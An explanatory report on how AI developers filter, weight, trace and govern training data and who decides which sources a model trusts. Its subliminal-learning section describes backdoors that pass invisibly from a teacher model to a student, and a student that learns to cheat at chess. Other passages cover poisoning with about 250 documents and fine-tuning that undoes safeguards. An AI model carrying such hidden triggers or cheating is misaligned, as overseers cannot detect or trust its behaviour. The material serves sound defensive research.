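Vetting also removes examples of what a model should recognise and avoid. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on data with the heaviest toxicity filtering wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. It also reports that quality filters improved models even when they removed more than 10% of the text, although removing data usually makes a model worse.

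Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether such text could be worth keeping. They trained models with a billion parameters on a clean web collection and added posts from 4chan until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so any difference came from the addition. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic:

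- a written instruction to be respectful
- further training on pairs of better and worse answers
- *steering*, in which a program finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushes the model away from it as it writes

An automatic service rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
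| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after each correction. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity mixed up with unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to suppress toxicity alone. Their measurements support this, since simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the 4chan-trained model than from that of the other model.

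Weak steering hardly affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering harmed it, more so in the model trained on 4chan. The benefit of steering shrank with more than 10% of 4chan text. Fine-tuning on example answers alone made little difference, with or without the 4chan text (37.6 against 39.3).

It isn't clear that false text would be useful in the same way, because abuse usually shows in the wording, while a false date looks just like a true one. Training on conspiracy theories might help a model recognise their typical style, but probably not a well-written falsehood.

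### Removing a subject completely

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of what filtering can achieve. The team tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, using fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the relevant documents.

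The filter used a list of technical terms that another model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the main collection. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a second classifier to choose some of them to keep for the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

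When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance on the stand-in facts. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

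The protection failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models trained on filtered data answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject, helped in this case, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

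If a developer trains a model only on vetted sources and then connects it to a search engine, the model will read unvetted pages whenever it answers a question, and its training may have given it little practice at judging them.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. This did not suppress the knowledge further, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the errors, which another model had written one document at a time, were not consistent with one another.

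Filtering worked here, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it did not make models easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in only a few documents, and not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. If they are right, removing every page about Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest should keep a model from learning the false claim that he won it, but filtering probably wouldn't remove a model's general tendency to accept claims from web pages.

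Pages about a subject are also easier to find than pages that contain falsehoods. Articles about viruses use words that few other articles use, but a false article about a vaccine shares nearly all its vocabulary with a true one. O'Brien and colleagues could accept removing too much because they wanted the model to know nothing about the subject. A developer who wants accurate answers about vaccines has to keep the true articles and remove nearly all the false ones, since a few hundred planted documents can be enough to teach a model some behaviours.

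### Taking in more and trusting it unequally

A developer can keep many sources and weight them differently, label them, or choose the order in which the model trains on them, instead of approving or rejecting each one.

Weighting has the best support. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures for each set of categories and used the results to predict the best proportions. These proportions raised the average on the nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu's filter did, although no step judged the quality of individual pages. Combining the filter with the new proportions raised the average to 56.2%.

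However, the best proportions depended on the test. The method sharply increased the share of science and technology for MMLU, the academic test, and favored home and hobbies for HellaSwag. These weights measure how useful a kind of page is for passing a test, so a topic could get a high weight even if many of its pages contained errors. To weight sources by trust, a developer would have to replace the tests with questions that have verified answers, including some on which the sources disagree.

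The evidence for labels is mixed. In pretraining experiments, labelling text with its web address raised average scores a little or not at all, while marking useful text greatly reduced the damage from junk. Li and colleagues also labelled each passage with its toxicity and then asked the model for harmless text. On one set of prompts, this lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 with a numerical label and to 19.0 with a label in words. On another set, it made little difference (from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively). An automatic service supplied the toxicity labels, but none can reliably rate the truth of billions of pages, so labels for trust would have to describe something easier to establish, such as who published the page.

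Kandpal and colleagues ran the one direct comparison, using models the size of Comma, and found that changing the order of training sources made almost no difference. A model trained mostly on patents and old books in the first third and on the best sources in the last third averaged 53.5%. A model trained on the same mixture from start to finish averaged 53.8%, and the main Comma model, with its special final stage, averaged 53.6% on the same basis. These were single runs, and the main model also used a different batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model). The tests did not cover facts on which the early and late sources disagreed, so a model might still give more weight to the sources it is trained on last.

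## Can the origin of training data be established?

A label that names a page's publisher helps only if the name is right. This is hard to ensure for training data, because people copy, translate and repackage text many times before a developer downloads it. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) uses the term "integrity" to cover where a document came from, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it is true. Documentation and digital signatures give evidence of origin, and hashes reveal later changes, but none of these tools tests whether a document is true.

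### One altered leaflet

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same digits, and changing one letter typically changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

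Suppose a health agency publishes a leaflet that gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller as 4 grams. The makers of a dataset download the leaflet and publish its hash beside its web address. An outsider later takes over the address and changes the 4 to an 8. A developer who downloads the leaflet and computes its hash will find that it doesn't match the published one, which proves that this is not the file the dataset's makers saw.

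The hash does not show what changed, who changed it, or which version is right. Checking it also depends on a trustworthy list of hashes, because an outsider who can replace both the leaflet and its published hash will produce a match.

A *digital signature* links the file to an identity. The agency signs the leaflet's hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. In the table, we assume that the agency signs every version it publishes.

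| What happened | Hash on the dataset's list | Agency's signature | Dose in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider changed the leaflet after the dataset's makers hashed it | No match | Invalid | Wrong |
| An outsider changed it before they hashed it | Match | Invalid | Wrong |
| The agency misprinted the dose | Match | Valid | Wrong |
| The agency corrected its misprint after they hashed it | No match | Valid | Right |

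If the agency misprints the dose, the leaflet passes both checks despite the error, and if the agency later corrects it, the corrected leaflet fails one of them.

C2PA is a standard for signing pictures, video and other media, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record can list the camera or program that made a picture and the edits that followed. It includes a hash of the picture, and the maker of the device or software signs the record. An editing program can add a signed entry that points back to the earlier ones.

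Signatures also depend on a trusted party, who must vouch that a key belongs to the agency or camera maker it names. Even then, a camera can validly sign a photograph of a faked picture on a screen. A missing origin record proves little, because many websites remove these records from uploaded pictures, and a paragraph copied from a signed document no longer carries the signature.

### What the dataset audits found

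Most web text has no digital signature, so the main evidence of its origin is what the makers of a dataset wrote down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, in which the makers record why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers and lawyers, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections. On the sites where developers find these datasets, 72% had no stated licence. The team cut that share to 30% by following each dataset back through earlier websites and papers. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost as people repackaged the data. Of the licences the team analysed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, 66% were in a different category from the one the dataset's author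 had chosen, often a more permissive one.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the initiative's larger audit, covers 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations. Measured in tokens, 21% of the text carried a licence that restricted commercial use, but 99.8% drew on at least one source with such a restriction. The restriction often came from the terms of OpenAI or another company whose model had written some of the data. Those terms forbid using the model's output to build a competitor. A developer who read only the dataset's licence could miss both the restriction and the fact that a model wrote some of the text.

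Both audits cover only public datasets and count licences, which are easier to compare than origins. Still, if a dataset's listed licence contradicts the one given by its source, there is an error somewhere in the record. Laws that require developers to disclose their training data depend on the same records.

### Which sources remain open

Access to web sources has narrowed at the same time. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that download web pages, to leave some or all of a site alone, but crawlers can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) followed about 14,000 domains that supply three open training sets. The share of text in those sets that came from sites completely blocking at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained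 sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service are stricter still, and restrict 45% of the text in C4, one of the three sets.

The latest figures depend heavily on which sites one counts:

- AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), from a little-known publisher, examined the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt it could read, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's. It had first reported 25.2% and 26.1%, because it wrongly counted sites that refused to show the file as blocking everyone.
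- Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. Between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. He took the sites from Common Crawl's own records, which leave out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains suggests that such lists miss about a third of opt-outs.

An opt-out may not be the site owner's own decision. On the Czech list, the default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of opt-outs. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports a similar default from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. From 15 September 2026, its default for newly added domains is to block training crawlers on pages with advertisements, though owners can change the setting. Cloudflare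 enforces the block in its own network, so the crawlers it recognises can't just ignore it.

Blocking also changes the mix of sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. According to Lawenda, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites, and popularity alone did not explain the gap. A developer who obeys these files and does nothing else will therefore collect a sample of news that is less reliable than the news on the web as a whole.

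### From an answer back to the training data

Tracing can also start from a model's answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in four steps:

1. Find each stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and would lose its match if it were any longer.
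2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long or unusual. For an answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer as a whole.

The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. An average search takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool showed documents containing those words and linked to the original web pages so that a user could judge the source.

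Liu and colleagues warn that a match should not be taken as the cause of the answer or as support for it. A page that debunks a claim may contain the same words as a page that makes it. The model may also have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which an exact search can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this problem with computer code. Renaming the variables breaks a long match into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranks first.

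*Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, aim at the cause directly. They estimate how the probability of an output *y* would change if a training document *z* had counted slightly more, without training the model again:

$$\text{influence}(z, y) \approx \nabla \log p(y)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(z)$$

The first term is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the output more probable, and the last is the direction in which the document pushes them. The score is high if the two align. *H* measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the parameters move, so a push counts for less in directions where the other data strongly constrains the parameters.

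Liu and colleagues think this calculation takes too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied an approximation of it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching only part of the training data. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared a theme with the output rather than its wording, so a search for matching words would have missed them.

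Even a perfect measure of influence would still need careful interpretation. In the earlier example, nine pages date a bridge to 1912, one dates it to 1921, and a model reproduces those frequencies. Removing one of the nine lowers the probability of 1912 from 90% to 89%, while removing the dissenting page raises it to 100%. If the model answers "1912", a search for matching text would find the nine pages, which decide the answer as a group but have little effect individually. It would miss the dissenting page, which has the largest individual effect.

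### When a model wrote the data

The origin of *synthetic data*, which a model produces, is the hardest to establish. Synthetic text often reads like human writing, and its origin includes whatever shaped the model that wrote it. It is also becoming more common. In the text datasets that the Data Provenance Initiative audited, the amount of synthetic text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% of it in 2024.

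One concern is *model collapse*, the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a model trained on human text generates the entire training set for the next model, which does the same for the one after it. Each training set is a limited sample, so rare material disappears by chance. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving the village out. Later models in the chain then cannot learn about it.

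Errors also accumulate when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose a simple model estimates only an average, such as people's height, from a fixed number of real measurements, and its error has variance *v*. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier result that an estimate from the same number of this model's outputs has variance 2*v*. Each further generation adds another *v*, so the tenth has a variance of 10*v*, and the variance keeps growing without limit.

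The result is very different if each new batch joins the old data instead of replacing it. The *k*th batch then makes up only 1/*k* of the total, so its random error moves the estimate only 1/*k* as far and adds *v*/*k*² to the variance. After *G* generations the total is

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{G^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

By the tenth generation, only a tenth of the data is real, but the variance is just 1.55*v*. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred when models trained on the accumulated real and synthetic data. *Position* (2025) adds that keeping a fixed proportion of real data is enough to prevent collapse but isn't necessary, since accumulating data also prevents it even though the real share shrinks towards zero.

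*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. Its experiments keep the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions of model collapse, and the strictest counts any loss compared with training on real data alone. A variance of 1.64*v* is a collapse by that definition, but not if collapse means an error that grows without limit.

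A developer can apply the accumulation result without knowing which documents are synthetic, as long as the old data stays in the collection. Adding new human writing is harder, because recent web pages include both human and synthetic text. Hashes help a little, because if a trustworthy archive recorded a page's hash in 2015, the page must be at least that old, so no present-day chatbot wrote it.

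### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Collapse at least makes a model measurably worse. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect that can leave no visible sign in the data, which they named *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment works like this:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This version is the *teacher*.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
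4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found the preference passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

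The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same model, so their parameters are arranged the same way. Instructing or fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls slightly changes how it produces everything, including numbers. When the student learns to reproduce those faint patterns, its parameters shift in a similar direction, and it picks up the preference for owls too. A model with different parameters can learn the same numbers through changes unrelated to owls.

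A developer can't find the problem by reading the data, because a list such as "412, 533, 654" contains no false statement and doesn't mention an animal. A matching hash would confirm only that nobody had altered the list. The developer would need to know which model produced the numbers, what instructions or training that model had received, and which base model it came from.

Findings from 2026 differ on how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation, leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with an add-on of the right size raised this to 50.4%, but only when the question came with the same standard opening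 instruction as in training. With no opening instruction, the figure was 12.9%. Much larger and much smaller add-ons weakened the effect, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can pass on more than simple preferences to other models. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour of this backdoor appears in the training data, so a content filter has nothing to detect. In a third experiment, a teacher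 that cheated at computer chess passed on the habit through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

For the French and chess figures, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. A stranger's web dataset wouldn't normally include these probabilities. The letter-counting student learned from ordinary text. All the successful students used LoRA, so these results don't contradict the finding that full fine-tuning removes the effect.

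A teacher model may influence a student without writing its training data. Many developers have one model score another's answers and train the second on the scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write nonsense words or numbers while a judge model with a preference for one animal rated them. The student's preference moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The changes were tiny, typically too small to alter which animal the student named, and they detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

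Testing the student only for the teacher's known traits may miss other traits it has picked up. In experiments with colour preferences, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student could pick up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking such transfer without knowing the trait in advance, and reports that it doesn't harm performance on the intended task. The method was tested on animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model.

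A record of origin would avoid some of this guesswork. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers log every source, how they collected it, its licence, the filters they applied, and the dataset version. For synthetic data, they would also have to log which model wrote or scored each item and that model's base model. Cryptographic proofs can show that a developer trained on the logged data, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls this verification "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". The proof will still be valid if someone enters the wrong teacher model in the log.

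## Who decides which sources a system trusts, and who should?

Even with an accurate record of where data came from, someone has to decide which sources to believe. A single employee can make that decision for every user by adding one sentence to a chatbot's instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

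Users caught this change because Grok showed its instructions to people who asked. Choices about training data are much harder to see from outside.

### What developers publish

Developers have published more about how a finished model should treat sources than about how they choose its training data.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On factual questions, a model should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On disputed subjects, it should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The passage doesn't define "reliable" or specify whose acceptance counts. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, as they did in the early 1980s, when most doctors accepted that stress caused stomach ulcers.

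This rule is a default that users and companies building on OpenAI's models can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies even though the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose.

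Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. The document also says that people can rely on an AI system, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust would fall if it got worse. The models in Learn2Discern, including an older Claude, did badly by a similar standard, because a news site's reliability barely affected how far they changed their answers.

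Both companies also separate believing a document from obeying it. By default, an instruction inside a web page has no authority over either company's models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception, added in October 2025, for cases where following a tool's output fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI also collects comments from the public and says it has made many changes in response, but the public has no vote. The company says its models do not yet fully follow the document. The release notes list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and the second clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

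The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and deliberately leaves out how training produces it. OpenAI's GPT-5 technical report names only broad kinds of training data, such as public web pages and material from partners, users and human trainers. Other large developers reveal little more. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the criteria and the companies changed between editions. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

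Some of these choices are commercial. OpenAI has licensed articles from the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, so negotiations can affect which newspapers its systems use.

Often nobody explicitly decides which sources a system should trust. Washington (2025), in *Fragile Foundations*, a report based partly on interviews with experts, concludes that most of the large models behind chatbots have no mechanism for determining which sources are authoritative. She gives the example of Google's AI search results, which in 2024 suggested cooking pizza with glue. A journalist traced the idea to a single Reddit post more than ten years old. In another example, a researcher asks about unemployment policy and gets an old version of a law because it appears more often in the training data than the current one.

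### What governments require

Four sets of government rules affect this choice, but only China's directly restricts which sources a developer may use.

| Rule | Main requirement | Does it control the choice of sources? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures on generative AI and standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Check each source before collecting from it and again before training | Yes | Measures in force since August 2023, standard since November 2025 |
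| European Union: AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | No, only disclosure | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California: AB 2013 | Publish a description of the training datasets | No, only disclosure | In effect since January 2026 |
| United States: Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles | Not directly; the principles concern answers | Signed in July 2025; guidance to agencies issued in December 2025 |

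Under the Chinese standard, a developer samples a source before collecting from it, and must not collect if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful. The developer checks again after collection and must not train on data from a source that exceeds the limit. A site with a million pages, 4% of them unlawful, therefore passes, although the developer still has to filter out the 40,000 unlawful pages. A site with 1,000 pages, 60 of them unlawful, fails, and the developer loses the other 940 as well. An earlier version from 2024 also included an instruction to combine foreign sources with Chinese ones in reasonable proportions.

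"Unlawful or harmful" means something quite different here from "inaccurate". The categories include inciting the overthrow of the state, damaging the nation's honour, and some falsehoods, such as rumours that disturb public order. A wrong date for a bridge doesn't count against a source, but an accurate account of the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, which China censors heavily, probably would. The standard is officially voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because regulators use it when they review chatbots before public release.

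The European summary must follow a template that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers name the main public datasets they used, describe other kinds of data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they downloaded, ranked by the amount of content. Since a few large sites supply most web text, this list should cover most of what a developer downloaded. It can leave out the other 90% of domains, and one of those could easily hold the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The template also doesn't require developers to report how many times they repeated each source, so a reader can't calculate how much influence a listed site had.

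California's law requires a general summary that includes the datasets' sources or owners, when the data was collected, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it was bought or licensed. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. xAI sued shortly before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets. A developer could comply with either the European or the Californian rule while training mostly on unreliable sites, as long as it described them properly.

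President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Under its first principle, truth-seeking, models must prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion given as an example. Companies can show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions or test results, so they may not have to change any training source. As with the Model Spec, somebody has to decide which information counts as reliable.

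### Wikipedia's list and the rating companies

Developers often rely on judgements that other people have already made about sources. Wikipedia has one of the most detailed sets. Its English edition keeps a list of frequently discussed sources, and an entry usually develops like this:

1. An editor asks on a public noticeboard whether a source is reliable, usually because of a dispute over an article.
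2. Other editors give examples of its accuracy, its errors and its corrections.
3. For a major decision, an editor who took no part closes the discussion and summarises the consensus, giving more weight to good arguments than to the number of people on each side.
4. After at least two substantial discussions, or one formal request for comment, editors can add the source to the list with links to the arguments.

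Ratings range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", meaning that editors should almost never cite the source. Editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017. Many ratings apply only to certain topics or periods. Editors treat Fox News as more reliable on general news than on politics and science, and they rate the technology site CNET lower for the period after it began publishing AI-written articles.

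Editors can reopen any entry on Wikipedia's source list, and anyone can read the full discussion behind it. But a few dozen volunteers may settle a question that affects thousands of articles. Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger argued in 2025 that the list shuts out conservative views and called for an end to source blacklists. Developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training and use it as a model of good text for their filters, so the volunteers' decisions indirectly influence AI systems, even if the developers have never read the list.

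NewsGuard's analysts score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering information responsibly, and 17.5 in total for disclosing its ownership, its management and the names of its writers. A site that failed only the first of these criteria would score 78, and an accurate site that failed only to disclose who owns it, runs it and writes for it would score 82.5. In practice, a site that repeatedly publishes falsehoods usually fails other criteria too, so it is unlikely to score as high as 78. Still, a developer who wants accurate training data would do better to use the separate criteria than the total.

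Critics of NewsGuard, including the conservative broadcaster Newsmax and Brendan Carr, now chairman of the US communications regulator, accuse it of bias against conservative outlets. The company replies that it applies the same criteria to every site and that some conservative outlets score higher than liberal ones. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, began investigating NewsGuard. The agency also approved a merger between two large advertising companies on the condition that they restrict their use of outside ratings of journalistic standards. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

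Rating companies deserve scrutiny for financial as well as political reasons. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it profits if developers take seriously its reports of chatbots repeating falsehoods. The reports may still be accurate, but this financial interest is a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests.

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings from different organisations and found that they generally correlated strongly. This makes it unlikely that one company's ratings are mostly the product of its own quirks, though all six groups of experts could still share an outlook that affects their ratings.

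### Replacing the reference work

Someone who distrusts Wikipedia's choice of sources can try to replace the encyclopedia. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Musk presented it as a correction to Wikipedia's political bias. The Grok model generates the articles and reviews the corrections readers suggest.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it cited sites such as Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and Infowars, a conspiracy-theory site, dozens of times.

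Using Wikipedia's own list to judge a rival is a bit circular, since Grokipedia exists because Musk rejects the judgement of Wikipedia's editors. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with quality ratings from outside researchers. Even without a list, a neo-Nazi forum is plainly a poor source for an encyclopedia, except as evidence of what its members say. A sentence with a bad citation can still be true, though, so counting citations is no substitute for checking the articles.

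Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite the new encyclopedia. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The model cited it on obscure subjects, such as the finances of Iranian organisations, but not on well-known controversies, such as the attack on the US Capitol, which resembles the pattern in data voids. The search analytics company Ahrefs examined ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts. Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 of them (1.9%), and English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million (21%).

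These citations could easily create a false appearance of agreement. If Grokipedia adapts a Wikipedia article and a chatbot cites both, a reader sees two sources where there is only one. If other websites then publish the chatbot's answer, the number of apparent sources grows again.

### The case for experts

Checking a claim about a drug interaction requires knowledge that most people don't have. Experts can read the trials behind the claim, notice a badly chosen comparison group and ask for the original data. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) suggests identifying authoritative sources on sensitive subjects and giving them extra weight. It also suggests that developers compare training data with fact-checking organisations' findings and help pay for that work.

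Some of the shortcuts Ferentinos and colleagues suggest would measure reputation more than accuracy. One is to give less weight to medical pages that mostly cite journals with a low impact factor, a figure based on how often other researchers cite a journal. Another, meant to find data voids, is to flag topics discussed mainly by sites with low PageRank. Dong and colleagues found that PageRank is only weakly related to accuracy, but the flag could still help find data voids if a person then checks the pages.

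The most serious objection is that experts can be slow to correct a shared error, as the World Health Organization was about airborne transmission of COVID-19. Admitting that an institution was wrong can also hurt an expert's career or relationship with an employer.

However, other experts exposed that error, and most of the public could not have. Besides including independent experts, developers could consider when a source made a claim in deciding how much to trust it. A health agency's guidance in the third month of a new virus deserves less confidence than its guidance on measles.

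### The case for the public

The choice of sources for a system that hundreds of millions of people consult affects what all of them are told, so the public has a claim to a say in it. Washington discusses several ways to give the public that say, such as citizens' assemblies on how models should behave. She also recommends that developers build organised, documented collections that serve their users, as libraries do.

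Ordinary people, as a group, judge news outlets fairly well. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But when the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

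Much of this success came from people distrusting sites they had never heard of. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who didn't know a site, the results got much worse. This distrust works well against fake news sites, which are usually obscure, but it would also penalise a careful new local paper. Judging whole outlets is also easier than judging technical claims. Even on a simple factual question, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, a public vote might well choose the wrong answer, Philadelphia, instead of Harrisburg.

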